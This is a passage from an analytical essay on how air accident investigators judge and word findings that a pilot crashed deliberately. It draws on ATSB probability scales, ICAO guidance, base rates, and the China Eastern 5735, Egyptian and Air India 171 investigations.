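| Extremely likely | At least 95% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely, or probable | At least 66% |
| More likely than not | Above 50% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |

The scheme drew objections after a Metro 23 airliner crashed near Lockhart River, Queensland, in May 2005. The Civil Aviation Safety Authority, Australia's regulator, told the inquest that 66% was too low to identify causes reliably. The state coroner thought that a percentage implied more precision than anyone can achieve about human behaviour. The ATSB answered that it meant the figure only as a guide to wording, and that any threshold, including the coroner's own, requires somebody to estimate a likelihood. That answer is convincing,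 because a reader who knows that "probable" means about two in three can at least dispute its use.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) judges each link in a chain of events separately. It may ask whether a shift roster probably caused fatigue, and then whether fatigue probably caused an error. If both links have a likelihood of 67%, the likelihood that the roster led to the error may be as low as 45%. The ATSB accepts this because it wants to find hazards far back in the chain. This method is dangerous when investigators suspect a deliberate crash. They might find that somebody probably moved the controls, that this person was probably the captain, and that he probably meant to crash. If each step is 67% likely, the whole accusation could be only 30% likely.

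The ATSB is especially cautious about suicide and sabotage. It prefers to leave such questions to police, and mentions them in a report only where readers need them to understand what happened. It also tells its investigators not to write "unlikely" when they merely lack evidence, but to say that they could not estimate the probability.

### ICAO's advice on wording

ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2020) has no percentages, but it does have rules about words:

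- A conclusion should be exactly as certain as the analysis behind it. If the analysis calls an event likely, so must the finding.
- Investigators who are certain of a cause should state it definitely. If they are only reasonably sure, they should add "probable" or "likely".
- Without enough evidence, they should not hesitate to say that the causes remain undetermined. They may give the most likely scenario, suitably qualified, but not a list of possible causes.
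- They should word causes so as to minimise any implication of blame, for example writing that an operator "did not notify" somebody instead of "failed to notify". But they should not leave out a cause because readers might infer blame from it.

ICAO had given the advice on certainty and blame since at least 2003. Under the first rule, the BEA should have qualified its finding that the Germanwings co-pilot had psychotic symptoms, as its experts did. The third rule would have allowed Malaysia's team to call a deliberate diversion the likely scenario while leaving the cause undetermined.

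Where investigators are permitted to give a "most likely scenario", they need to do so carefully. As the ATSB points out, such phrases only rank explanations against each other. The most likely of five explanations for a crash may still be less than 50% likely.

### How investigators build a finding of intent

No instrument records intent, so investigators infer it from several kinds of evidence, each with its own way of misleading them.

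Investigators usually begin by excluding faults. Engineers work out what a particular failure would have made the recorders show, then compare that with the recording. A conflict between the two is strong evidence against that failure, as with the suspected elevator failures on EgyptAir 990. Finding no trace of a fault is much weaker evidence that none occurred, as the 737 rudder jams showed.

Investigators sometimes reject a mechanical explanation because it requires too great a coincidence. After a Whyalla Airlines aircraft lost both engines off South Australia in 2000, the ATSB concluded that the two failures were connected. The state coroner thought they were independent, and objected that the ATSB should have dismissed independent failure "on a scientific basis rather than a statistical one". The ATSB replied that statistics are a normal part of science, and that it had started from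 the view that the failures were independent and changed its mind as evidence came in. The same kind of reasoning applies to SilkAir 185, whose two recorders stopped minutes apart. It is sound only if the failures would have been independent, because an undiscovered fault that can cause both removes the coincidence.

A second kind of evidence is an action that needs several distinct movements. A knee or a falling clipboard might knock a single lever. But according to the NTSB, the switches that cut off fuel to a 767's engines are spring-loaded, and a pilot has to pull each one up out of its notch before moving it. To disconnect the autopilot without setting off a warning, the pilot must either click a button twice within half a second or move a separate switch on the instrument panel.

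Movements like these are good evidence that a person acted on purpose, but not that the person wanted the result. In January 1989 the crew of a British Midland 737 deliberately shut down a healthy engine, believing it was the damaged one, and crashed near Kegworth, England, killing 47 people. A mistaken belief can produce a long series of careful, coordinated actions, so investigators also have to ask whether any such belief would explain the whole series.

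A pilot who has made a mistake normally reacts when the aircraft starts to dive, so the absence of any attempt to recover is some evidence that the dive was deliberate. Investigators must first show that the pilot was conscious, knew about the danger and had time to act. A pilot who is disoriented in cloud may not try to recover either. The Germanwings and LAM recordings rule out unconsciousness, because somebody kept adjusting the aircraft's speed during the descent. For SilkAir 185 and MH370, the recorded evidence ends too soon to show whether anyone tried to save the aircraft.

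### Psychological autopsy

Investigators may also study the pilot's life through a psychological autopsy, in which an examiner interviews relatives, friends, colleagues and doctors, reads medical and financial records, and reconstructs the person's state of mind in the weeks before death. Edwin Shneidman, Norman Farberow and Robert Litman developed the method in Los Angeles in the late 1950s, when the county coroner wanted help with drug deaths that might have been accidents or suicides.

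Interviews with a pilot's friends, relatives and doctors can uncover facts that flight recorders cannot, such as a hidden illness, but nearly everyone interviewed already knows about the suspicion. A friend who has read that the pilot crashed on purpose may now remember an ordinary bad mood as a warning. Relatives may conceal problems out of grief or shame, or because compensation depends on the answer. The most useful witnesses can also refuse to be interviewed, as the Germanwings co-pilot's family and private doctors did.

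Even an accurate interview is easy to overrate, because distress is far more common than deliberate crashes. *Airplane Pilot Mental Health and Suicidal Thoughts* (Wu et al., 2016) reports an anonymous survey of airline pilots. Of the 1,848 who answered the questions on depression, 12.6% met the threshold for it, and 4.1% reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. Even if every pilot who crashes deliberately were depressed, depression would be only about eight times as common among them as among the pilots surveyed, so discovering it could multiply the odds of intent by about eight at most. The survey's volunteers may not represent all pilots, but a somewhat different percentage would not make depression proof of intent.

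Interviews that suggest nothing was wrong are also limited evidence. People sometimes hide their plans, so seeming cheerful in the last week makes suicide less likely but comes nowhere near ruling it out.

### How often pilots crash on purpose

The number of deliberate crashes affects how much evidence investigators need, and the best counts come from the United States. In studies published in 2007 and 2014, Lewis and colleagues at the FAA's medical research institute found 16 pilot suicides among 3,648 fatal accidents from 1993 to 2002, and 8 among 2,758 from 2003 to 2012. Together, that is about one in 267 fatal accidents.

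This base rate has serious selection problems. Lewis and colleagues counted a crash only if the NTSB had classified it as suicide, so the total depends on the NTSB's own standard of proof. If investigators are reluctant to conclude that a crash was suicide, the recorded rate falls, and the low rate then seems to justify their reluctance. Cases with a note or a witness are also easier to classify.

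Most fatal aviation accidents in the United States are not very comparable to airline accidents because they involve light aircraft on private flights, usually without recorders and often with only the pilot aboard. Airline pilots have more medical checks and normally fly with another pilot. There are too few suspected airline cases to calculate a reliable rate, and the count changes noticeably depending on whether it includes SilkAir 185 and EgyptAir 990.

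The denominator also includes crashes that nobody would suspect were deliberate, such as a collision or an engine failure on take-off. Deliberate acts must make up a much larger share of crashes where tests found no fault and one pilot was alone at the controls, but nobody has a good figure for that group.

### An invented example

Suppose a cargo aircraft descends steadily into the sea while the first officer is alone in the cockpit. The recorder shows that he lowered the target altitude in three steps, increased the speed and ignored two radio calls. Investigators judge this combination 50 times as likely if he meant to crash as if he did not, so the odds that he meant to crash become 50 times what they were before this evidence was considered.

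The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that an explanation is true with the chance that it is false. Odds of 1 to 9 mean one chance in ten. To account for new evidence, investigators multiply the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the explanation is true than if it is false.

Suppose investigators then find that somebody pulled the control column back hard in the last four seconds. The first officer could have meant to crash and then changed his mind, but they judge the pull five times less likely if he meant to crash than if he did not, so they divide the odds of a deliberate crash by five.

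| Starting odds of intent | Evidence | Resulting odds | Probability of intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Altitude and speed changes, silence | 50 to 9 | About 85% |
| 1 to 9 | The same, plus the late pull | 10 to 9 | About 53% |
| 1 to 99 | Altitude and speed changes, silence | 50 to 99 | About 34% |

If the probability of intent is 85%, an Australian investigator could call it likely and an English inquest could record suicide, but a criminal court should acquit. At 53%, the inquest could still record suicide, but the investigator could no longer call intent likely. At 34%, neither could make the finding, even though the recording is the same as in the first row. If investigators started from the American count of one accident in 267, the first evidence would raise the probability to only about 16%.

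People can agree on what a recording shows and still disagree about whether the pilot acted deliberately. Egypt and the NTSB disputed the technical evidence from EgyptAir 990, but Egypt also thought it very improbable that an experienced pilot with a son about to marry would kill 217 people. If someone considers a deliberate act unlikely enough beforehand, even strong evidence from the recorders would leave room for doubt.

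The figures in the example are judgements, and two common mistakes would inflate the result. One is using the pilot being alone to set the starting odds and then counting it again as evidence. The other is treating each altitude change as independent, because a pilot who made one for an innocent reason might well make the next for the same reason. The "not deliberate" hypothesis must also include faults nobody has thought of.

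In the 1938 Australian case *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, Justice Dixon wrote that a court cannot find a fact through a "mere mechanical comparison of probabilities" without actually believing it. Under the *Briginshaw* principle, courts look for clearer evidence when an allegation is serious, inherently unlikely or grave in its consequences. The starting odds already account for inherent unlikelihood. A serious accusation is not less likely to be true, but it does more harm if it is false, so investigators should respond to seriousness by demanding a higher probability. If they also raise the threshold because suicide is rare, they count its rarity twice.

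### What the five reports stated

The wording of the five official reports separates most clearly by act, intent and motive.

| Crash and report | Act | Intent | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilkAir 185, Indonesia, 2000 | Could not determine why the aircraft left its cruising altitude | No finding | No finding |
| EgyptAir 990, NTSB, 2002 | Control movements by the relief first officer | Why he acted was "not determined" | Not determined, in the same sentence |
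| LAM 470, Namibia, 2016 | Inputs by "the person believed to be the captain" | Not stated in the sentence on cause | Not stated there |
| Germanwings 9525, BEA, 2016 | "action of the co-pilot" | "deliberate and planned"; he "decided to commit suicide" | No reason given for the suicide |
| MH370, Malaysia, 2018 | Diversion "likely resulted from manual inputs" | Loss of communications, "whether with intent or otherwise" | No finding |

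None of the five gives a motive for a crash. The BEA came closest when it suggested that the Germanwings co-pilot had hidden his illness out of "probable fear" of losing his ability to fly professionally, in a passage that the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. The BEA qualified this explanation with "probable" but stated the suicide without qualification. On the BEA's website, *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* has the heading "Deliberate flight into terrain". Under ICAO's rule, unqualified wording means that the investigators were certain.

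Strength of evidence does not fully explain the differences in wording. Namibia's evidence that somebody flew a working aircraft into the ground was almost as strong as the BEA's. Its investigators had no evidence comparable to the Germanwings rehearsal, but they did not explain whether this was why they left out intent. Without a published scale of confidence, readers cannot tell whether investigators omit intent because they doubt it or because their policy is not to address it.

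### Should safety bodies state intent at all?

One argument against finding that a pilot crashed deliberately is that safety investigations lack the protections of a trial. A trial gives the accused a lawyer, rules on admissible evidence and the right to question witnesses. Safety investigators generally have no formal rules of evidence, and the pilot they suspect is usually dead, yet their conclusion may become the final public word on whether that person was a murderer. This is a good reason to require a higher standard of proof than "more likely than not" and to let the pilot's family comment on the draft. It is a weaker reason to make no finding, because a dead pilot will not be tried in court either.

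Another objection, raised in IFALPA's *Removal of causes in final reports* (2023), is that a paragraph headed "causes" is often the only part of a report that anyone reads, even when the full text runs to hundreds of pages. In 2010, Robert MacIntosh of the NTSB asked in the magazine of the International Society of Air Safety Investigators (ISASI) whether it was time to drop the cause statement. In a 2008 working paper, ICAO considered replacing "causes" with "contributing factors", and it now lets States use either term or both.

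Listing the findings on Germanwings under the heading "contributing factors" would have the advantage of putting the failures of medical certification on the same level as the co-pilot's action instead of below it. But investigators would still have to describe that action and decide whether to state that it was intentional.

ICAO argues that investigators jeopardise prevention if they omit an established cause to avoid implying blame, and this argument applies equally to intent. The ATSB sets a sensible limit by asking whether readers need the information to understand what happened. A report that followed this test would state the Germanwings co-pilot's intent but omit speculation about his private life that had no bearing on his fitness to fly.

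It is better to state the act, intent and motive in separate sentences, with a defined probability word wherever the evidence is not certain. A family or a foreign government could then contest the finding on intent without denying that the pilot moved the controls. For EgyptAir 990, the NTSB could have written that the relief first officer's inputs caused the dive, that he probably made them deliberately, and that it did not know why. Egypt would still have objected, but the disagreement would have been about a stated probability.

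## China Eastern 5735 and States that do not publish

Rules about the wording of a finding matter only if a State publishes one. On 21 March 2022, China Eastern Airlines Flight 5735, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou, dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside in southern China, killing all 132 people aboard. By the fourth anniversary of the crash, China had not published a final report or any explanation of the dive.

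China was the State of Occurrence, Registry and Operator. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), which also regulates the country's airlines, ran the safety investigation. The United States took part through the NTSB as the State of Design and Manufacture. After EgyptAir 990, two governments with access to the same evidence argued about it in print. In this case, only the Americans could have contradicted the CAAC, and under Annex 13 they needed its consent.

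### What China disclosed

Early official statements were fairly open about the investigation. Three days after the crash, a CAAC official said the cockpit voice recorder's storage appeared to be in relatively good shape, according to Reuters' *China examines cockpit voice recorder from crashed airliner*. In its preliminary report a month later, the CAAC described both recorders as heavily damaged and said it had found nothing abnormal in the aircraft, the crew or the weather (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022).

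In May 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that American officials' preliminary view was that somebody in the cockpit had commanded the dive, and Fortune (2022) repeated the story. According to *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026), the officials were concentrating on a pilot but thought an intruder was also possible. The CAAC has denied that the crash was intentional.

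The accident blog Fear of Landing's *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* traces what the CAAC disclosed after that.

| Date | CAAC's disclosure |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | The accident was "very complicated and extremely rare", and the investigation was continuing |
| March 2024 | Crew, maintenance staff and controllers had met requirements; no dangerous weather at the crash site and no evidence of dangerous goods aboard |
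| March 2025 | Nothing |
| May 2025 | Refused a citizen's request for a progress report, citing risks to "national security and social stability" |
| March 2026 | Nothing |

The CAAC thus did not publish two of the anniversary statements due under Annex 13. Those it did publish described conditions before the dive and contained almost nothing about the dive. They are also compatible with a deliberate act, since investigators would expect to find a properly licensed crew, a sound aircraft and good weather if a pilot had crashed on purpose.

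### How the recorder data became public

American law requires the NTSB to keep its records of a foreign investigation confidential only until the State leading it publishes its final report or two years have passed since the crash, whichever comes first. The United States has notified ICAO of this difference from Annex 13.

Just before the second anniversary of the crash, Sathya Silva, who led the American side, explained the Freedom of Information Act to Lin Hang, the head of the CAAC's accident investigation division. Their exchange appears in *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an online copy of documents that the NTSB released under the Act. Silva wrote that the NTSB would prefer the CAAC to release the data in its own final report, but that the NTSB would have to answer any request. Lin asked for a video meeting in his reply, the rest of which the NTSB blacked out.

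In January 2026, a Chinese citizen made the request that led to the release. The Board answered on 29 April and posted its recorder report on its website on 1 May. According to Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735* (2026), a critical account on an aviation blog, the Board had found 2,818 relevant pages and released 1,959. Chinese platforms began removing posts about the documents within about a day.

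The two-year limit gives the public a safeguard when the State leading an investigation stops communicating, though it worked slowly here, because the recorder report dated from July 2022. The limit may also encourage a government that wants to keep control of a sensitive case to send its damaged recorders to a laboratory in a country without such a law.

### What the flight recorder showed

According to the recorder report, both engines' fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff" while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet, and the engines then slowed. The order matters because, if the engines had failed first, a crew might have moved the switches as part of a restart. As on the 767, a pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, and the two are close enough for one hand to move both.

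The Board mentioned the switches to explain why the data ended. The flight data recorder took its power from the engine generators and had no battery, so it stopped when the engines slowed, at about 26,000 feet. By Fliegerfaust's account, this was roughly 23 seconds after the switches moved. The dive lasted between two and three minutes, so most of it is missing from the flight data.

The Board published graphs of the last 90 seconds without interpreting them. Fear of Landing reads them as showing steady flight until the final half-minute, when both control columns moved forward, the elevators moved nose-down, and the control wheels turned repeatedly back and forth. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told The New York Times that a pilot who wants to roll an aircraft turns the wheel smoothly, so the back-and-forth movement suggested that two people were fighting over it. Another consultant,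 John Cox, agreed that the commands came from the cockpit but said the evidence of a struggle was "not overwhelming or totally conclusive", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the article, *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026).

The case for a deliberate shutdown is strong, but the case for a struggle is weaker. The captain's and first officer's control wheels are linked, so investigators cannot tell from their movement how many people were holding them. Tony Stanton, an Australian consultant quoted by Regan, also cautioned that investigators have to interpret control movements during a violent upset together with the voice recording and validated data.

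Regan also quotes the analyst David Soucie, who argued that pilots who had shut off the fuel by mistake would have tried to restore it. This is reasonable, but the recording ended seconds after the shutdown, and nobody outside the investigation can know what a pilot tried later. According to flight-tracking data, the aircraft climbed briefly from about 7,400 to 8,600 feet before its final plunge. Somebody may have pulled out of the dive, or the aircraft may have pitched up by itself, as airliners tend to do at excessive speed.

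### What only the voice recording could show

The data cannot show who moved the switches. Three pilots were on the flight deck: a captain with 6,709 flying hours; a first officer with 31,769, one of the airline's most experienced pilots; and a second officer with 556, who was there to gain experience. Fear of Landing notes that nobody outside the investigation knows who was at the controls.

The cockpit voice recorder had its own battery and could run for at least ten minutes without the engines. The first attempt to download it produced unintelligible noise. NTSB engineers traced the problem to broken connections, rebuilt the connector pin by pin, and recovered all four channels in excellent quality. They gave the audio to the CAAC and, as is normal, kept no copy. But they kept their working files from the flight data recorder, which is why those could be released.

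China could publish the relevant parts of a transcript without releasing the audio, as the BEA did for Germanwings. Its silence has encouraged accusations against two pilots. A theory on Chinese social media blamed the captain and portrayed the first officer as powerless to stop him, while commentators abroad have speculated about the first officer and an alleged demotion that the CAAC has not confirmed. At least one of them is innocent, and neither family has an official finding to contest.

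The NTSB said its work had found no safety issues, according to AsiaOne, and that China was responsible for determining the cause, according to AVweb. Chen and Broderick, in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash*, likewise reported that the NTSB's analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash. This was the most urgent finding for airlines flying the 737. But the NTSB represented the State that designed the aircraft. Its statement does not settle whether there was a problem in how the airline selected, supported or supervised its pilots, which only the CAAC had the evidence to judge.

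### Why a State may hold back

China has given its reason only in its refusal of May 2025. The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash* also mentions reports that the final report had not appeared because of national security. Publishing a cause could embarrass the government. An Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal noted that China Eastern is one of four major state-owned airlines. The CAAC licensed the crew and supervises the airline, so if there had been warning signs in a pilot's health or grievances, the investigators might have to criticise their own organisation. According to the New York Times, the authorities under Xi Jinping treat major disasters as potential threats to social stability.

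Liability probably matters less. Chinese rules at the time capped an airline's liability for a death on a domestic flight at 400,000 yuan, but the cap did not apply if the airline's staff had caused the loss intentionally or recklessly in the course of their work. A finding of intent could therefore have raised the compensation China Eastern owed. But even 3 million yuan for each of the 123 passengers would total 369 million yuan, which a large state airline could afford.

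The stigma of a finding of suicide and mass murder is harder to measure. It affects the pilot's family and colleagues as well as the airline, and Egypt's objections to the EgyptAir 990 report in 2002 showed how strongly a country may resist such a finding. A regulator might also fear, as after Germanwings, that publicity would lead other pilots to hide an illness.

A 2026 crash in Beijing suggests that stigma alone does not explain China's silence about flight 5735. On 26 June a private pilot flew a two-seat aircraft into the CITIC Tower, killing himself and injuring 13 people. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything We Know About The Crash* reports that the government first removed posts and videos about it. But AVweb's *Chinese Authorities Say Beijing Tower Crash Was Deliberate* reports that within about a week, district officials attributed the crash to "personal reasons" and described the pilot's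 insomnia, anxiety and diary entries about ending his life. The authorities were willing to call a crash deliberate, and to publish private details that a safety body would normally protect, when the pilot worked for neither the State nor an airline. The cases differ in other ways, however. Thousands of people could have seen the aircraft hit the tower, so officials could hardly have stayed silent for four years.

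A missing report is not by itself evidence of a deliberate crash. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that States had completed only 63% of the accident reports due from investigations between 2019 and 2023, according to Fliegerfaust. Most of the missing reports must concern ordinary accidents, which States fail to report on for lack of money, staff or interest. In the China Eastern case, the suspicion rests on the fuel switches.

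### Egypt and two suspected bombs

If national interest shapes what States say, a government is likely to welcome a finding of sabotage in one crash and resist it in another, depending on whom it would embarrass. Egypt investigated one crash of each kind within seven months.

On 31 October 2015, Metrojet Flight 9268, an Airbus A321 taking Russian tourists home from Sharm el-Sheikh, broke up over the Sinai peninsula, killing all 224 people aboard. The local branch of Islamic State claimed responsibility. Britain and Russia suspended flights to the resort within a week. On 17 November the head of Russia's security service said that a home-made bomb had destroyed the aircraft and that experts had found traces of explosive on the wreckage. Egypt's investigators nevertheless reported in December that they had so far found no evidence of a terrorist act. In February, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi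 acknowledged that terrorists had brought the aircraft down.

Egypt had reason to be cautious because it depends heavily on tourism, and any bomb on that flight had almost certainly gone aboard at an Egyptian airport. Russia also had reason to be cautious, because it had begun air strikes in Syria a month before the crash and a bomb would look like retaliation. Russia confirmed the bomb four days after the Islamic State attacks in Paris.

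EgyptAir Flight 804, an Airbus A320 flying from Paris to Cairo, crashed in the Mediterranean on 19 May 2016, killing all 66 people aboard. That day Egypt's aviation minister said terrorism was more likely than a technical failure. Nobody claimed responsibility. The aircraft had sent automatic messages about smoke in a toilet and in the electronics bay below the cockpit. In December Egypt announced it had found traces of explosive on victims' remains and referred the case to prosecutors.

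The BEA disagreed publicly in July 2018, saying that a cockpit fire was the most likely explanation. It complained that Egyptian investigators had not followed up its proposals for more work on the wreckage and the recorded data because they considered a malicious act established and thought only the judiciary should handle the matter. Egypt still attributed the crash to explosives in its final report in 2024, while the BEA continued to favour a cockpit fire fed by leaking oxygen.

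The pattern fits Egypt's incentives. A bomb loaded in Paris would have been chiefly France's failure, while a fire raised questions about EgyptAir's maintenance and crew. France also had interests at stake, since a fire cleared the airport in Paris but cast doubt on an aircraft designed in France. Two cases cannot prove that interest determined Egypt's position, and a government can sincerely believe a view that serves it. But Egypt was slower to accept a bomb where the public evidence for one was stronger, which is hard to explain by caution alone.

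The EgyptAir 804 case also shows that a finding of sabotage can obstruct accident prevention as much as failing to publish findings does. By Egypt's account, the referral to prosecutors effectively ended the safety investigation, although Annex 13 would have allowed it to continue. If the BEA was right, a fire hazard involving crew oxygen received too little attention.

### The risk of imitation

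The best argument for not publishing is that publicity may lead to imitation. In 1974 the American sociologist David Phillips published a study of suicides that had made the front page of The New York Times between 1947 and 1968. For each one, he compared the number of suicides in the United States in the following period with the number in the same months of the year before and the year after. Suicides rose above the expected level after 26 stories and fell below it after seven. After Marilyn Monroe's death in 1962, they rose by about 12%.

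Phillips then applied the idea to aircraft in a 1978 article in Science, which examined 18 highly publicised murder-suicides from 1968 to 1973. Fatal crashes of private and business aircraft increased in the days after the stories. The increase was larger when newspapers gave a story more space, and it occurred mainly in the states where the story appeared. He concluded that some of the crashes were murder-suicides that looked like accidents.

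If this is right, a report on a pilot who killed his passengers is about the most dangerous story an accident body could publish. However, Phillips inferred from the timing of crashes that some were deliberate, and did not show that any particular one was. The FAA researchers later counted about one suicide in 267 fatal accidents, which makes his inference difficult. At that rate, even if publicity had doubled pilot suicides for a week, fatal crashes would have risen by less than half of one per cent, far too little to notice. A visible increase therefore requires either a great many undetected suicides or another explanation, such as chance.

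Later researchers have supported the general effect more than the aviation one. Ronald Kessler and Horst Stipp rechecked Phillips's 1982 study linking suicides in television soap operas to real deaths and found that he had misdated eight of the 13 stories. The effect disappeared with the correct dates. But in a 2020 BMJ paper, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues combined the better studies and found that suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports described the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. They found no clear effect from general reporting about suicide.

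In 2018 Tanja Laukkala and colleagues examined whether pilots had imitated the Germanwings crash. In the NTSB's records, pilot suicides accounted for six of 1,292 fatal accidents in the five years before the crash and three of 454 in the two years after it. That share is 40% higher, but with so few cases the true change could have been anything from a large fall to a fourfold rise. German records contained no pilot suicides in either period.

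A rough calculation helps to compare the risk of imitation with the benefit of reform. Suppose that airline pilots crash deliberately once every six years worldwide, which is about the rate if SilkAir 185, EgyptAir 990, LAM 470, Germanwings 9525 and China Eastern 5735 were all deliberate, and that a published finding raises the risk by 30% for two months. The chance of an extra crash would be about one in 120. A safety measure that reduced the risk by only 1% would offset that in five years. The estimate ignores private pilots, and nobody knows the size of either effect, but imitation would have to be much stronger than the studies suggest to outweigh a modest reform.

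The comparison also makes silence look better than it is, because China Eastern 5735 still made headlines around the world as a suspected pilot suicide in 2022 and again in 2026, with speculation about a fight in the cockpit and few facts to restrain it. How suicides are reported seems to matter. After Vienna's newspapers agreed in 1987 to stop sensational coverage of suicides on the underground, suicides and attempts there fell by more than 80% within six months. An accident body can take the same approach by leaving out unnecessary detail about the method, not presenting the act as a solution to the pilot's troubles, and publishing in the dry language of a technical report.

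China has not published the evidence that would help regulators choose a remedy after China Eastern 5735. The cockpit held three people, one more than the minimum many airlines adopted after the Germanwings crash. If one pilot overcame two colleagues within seconds, a second person offers much less protection than airlines assumed when they adopted that rule, and they should put more effort into medical checks and peer support. If the colleagues nearly recovered the aircraft, training pilots to respond faster might prevent another crash. If an intruder got in, the weakness was the cockpit door. The four channels of audio held in Beijing could probably show which of these happened.

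## Air India 171: suspicion before the final report

Thirty days after the crash of Air India 171, India disclosed that the aircraft's fuel switches had moved to cutoff, and the press was discussing the pilots' guilt that same morning. China disclosed almost nothing about the dive of China Eastern 5735, and the public learned only four years later that its fuel switches had also moved to cutoff.

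On 12 June 2025 Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787-8 bound for London Gatwick, took off from Ahmedabad, lost height almost at once and hit a medical college hostel less than a nautical mile beyond the runway. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people aboard and 19 on the ground. India was the State of Occurrence, Registry and Operator, so its Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB India) leads the safety investigation. The NTSB represents the State of Design and Manufacture, with advisers from Boeing, the engine maker GE and the FAA. As of early December 2026, AAIB India had not published its final report, and no official body had found that either pilot did anything wrong.

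### What the preliminary report disclosed

The 787 carried two combined recorders, each storing both flight data and cockpit sound. Impact and fire damaged the rear recorder too badly for a normal download. The forward recorder had its own power supply and kept running after the engines failed, so investigators have a record of the whole sequence, unlike in the China Eastern 5735 investigation. AAIB India's *Preliminary Report* (2025), dated 12 July, gives times in UTC, five and a half hours behind Indian time.

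| Time | What the recorder captured |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft leaves the ground |
| 08:08:42 | Speed peaks at 180 knots; immediately afterwards the two engines' fuel switches go from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart |
| 08:08:47 | Both engines have slowed below idle; an emergency turbine driven by the airflow starts to supply hydraulic power |
| 08:08:52 | The switch for engine 1 returns to "run" |
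| 08:08:56 | The switch for engine 2 returns to "run" |
| 08:09:05 | One of the pilots transmits a mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The recording stops |

Once the switches were back in "run", both engines relit automatically. Engine 1 had begun to regain speed when the aircraft hit the hostel, but engine 2 had not.

AAIB India described the pilots' conversation in two sentences, reporting that "one of the pilots is heard asking the other why did he cutoff" and that the other pilot responded that he did not. The bureau did not quote their words, say which man asked the question, or give a time for it, although it timed nearly everything else to the second. The time matters because a pilot who spoke within a second or two of the cutoff may have seen a switch move, while one who spoke later may have seen the engine displays and guessed the reason.

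AAIB India also reported a possible innocent explanation. In 2018 the FAA had warned airlines that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged, so a pilot might move one without first lifting it. The 787's switches have a similar design. The FAA recommended inspections but did not require them, and Air India told investigators it had not carried them out. The part of the cockpit that holds the switches had been replaced in 2019 and 2023 for other reasons, and nobody had reported a switch defect since. Later in July 2025, Air India said it had checked the locks on its 787s and 737s and found no problem. A missing lock would make an accidental movement easier, but both locks would have had to be missing and something would have had to knock the two switches a second apart.

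An electrical fault is also possible, because the recorder stores the switch position that the aircraft registers, not whether someone moved the switch. Such a fault would have to cut off both engines, then clear separately for each. That seems less likely than somebody moving the switches, but the preliminary report doesn't describe any test for such a fault. If somebody did move the switches, the published facts don't show who it was or what that person thought he was doing.

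The wreckage alone would have been misleading. Investigators found both thrust levers near idle, but the flight recorder showed that they had stayed at take-off power until the impact. They also found both fuel switches in "run", which was their position at the end of the flight, but the recorder showed that both had earlier been in "cutoff" for about ten seconds.

### How two sentences became a theory

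On the morning of publication, Business Today's *Air India crash initial report out* (2025) turned AAIB India's paraphrase into quoted dialogue. The headline of Kerala Kaumudi's *Co-pilot was flying plane, asked why he switched off fuel supply* (2025) could easily be read as saying that the co-pilot asked the question, though the article itself did not say which pilot asked it.

The preliminary report also stated that the co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring. From this, people could reason that the co-pilot was using his hands to fly, so the captain must have moved the fuel switches. This is a guess about where the pilots' hands were, and nothing that AAIB India has published from the cockpit recording supports it.

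*Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes an early assessment by anonymous American officials that Reuters had reported in 2025. The officials thought the cockpit conversation supported the view that the captain had cut the fuel. AAIB India replied that it was "too early to reach any definite conclusions", and the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the press reports premature and speculative. If the officials had learned what was on the recording through the investigation, they broke Annex 13's confidentiality rule by disclosing it.

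At the end of July an Indian member of parliament, K. Sudhakaran, asked the government about concerns that the preliminary report had attributed the crash to pilot error too soon. According to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Report of AAIB* (2025), the minister answered that the preliminary report "does not contain any conclusion". That is correct, but investigators also influence readers by choosing what to publish. AAIB India had two hours of cockpit audio and published the gist of the one exchange that made each pilot a suspect.

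In February 2026 the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera reported, citing unnamed sources, that investigators were preparing to attribute the crash to a deliberate act by one of the pilots. AAIB India said reports that it had reached a conclusion were incorrect and speculative. The claim remains unconfirmed. Even if the sources described a draft report accurately, other States had not yet commented on any draft.

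### The affidavit of July 2026

The fullest account of the investigation since the preliminary report is an affidavit that AAIB India's director general filed in the Supreme Court of India in July 2026. In it, he opposed requests for a separate inquiry and for the cockpit recordings.

The bureau argued against a separate inquiry on the grounds that the Chicago Convention, Annex 13 and Indian law form "a complete code", according to Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct*. It said these rules give AAIB India investigative authority "primarily and exclusively", in Yadav's paraphrase, and leave no legal basis for a parallel body. ThePrint's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) quotes a further argument, that a crash on an international flight falls under a "treaty-governed investigation" in which other States have defined rights.

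The treaty supports only part of the bureau's claim to exclusive authority. Annex 13 makes India responsible for the safety investigation, and two rival safety investigations into one crash would confuse the States taking part. But the annex lets each State decide which body does the work, and India's own safety investigation of Air India 182 was a judicial inquiry. Annex 13 also allows for separate proceedings on blame by courts and prosecutors, so it cannot make a safety bureau the only body allowed to examine a crash. The claim therefore depends mainly on Indian legislation.

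On the recordings, the bureau relied on Rule 17 of India's 2025 investigation rules. The Indian Express' *Air India crash* (2026) sets out its main provisions:

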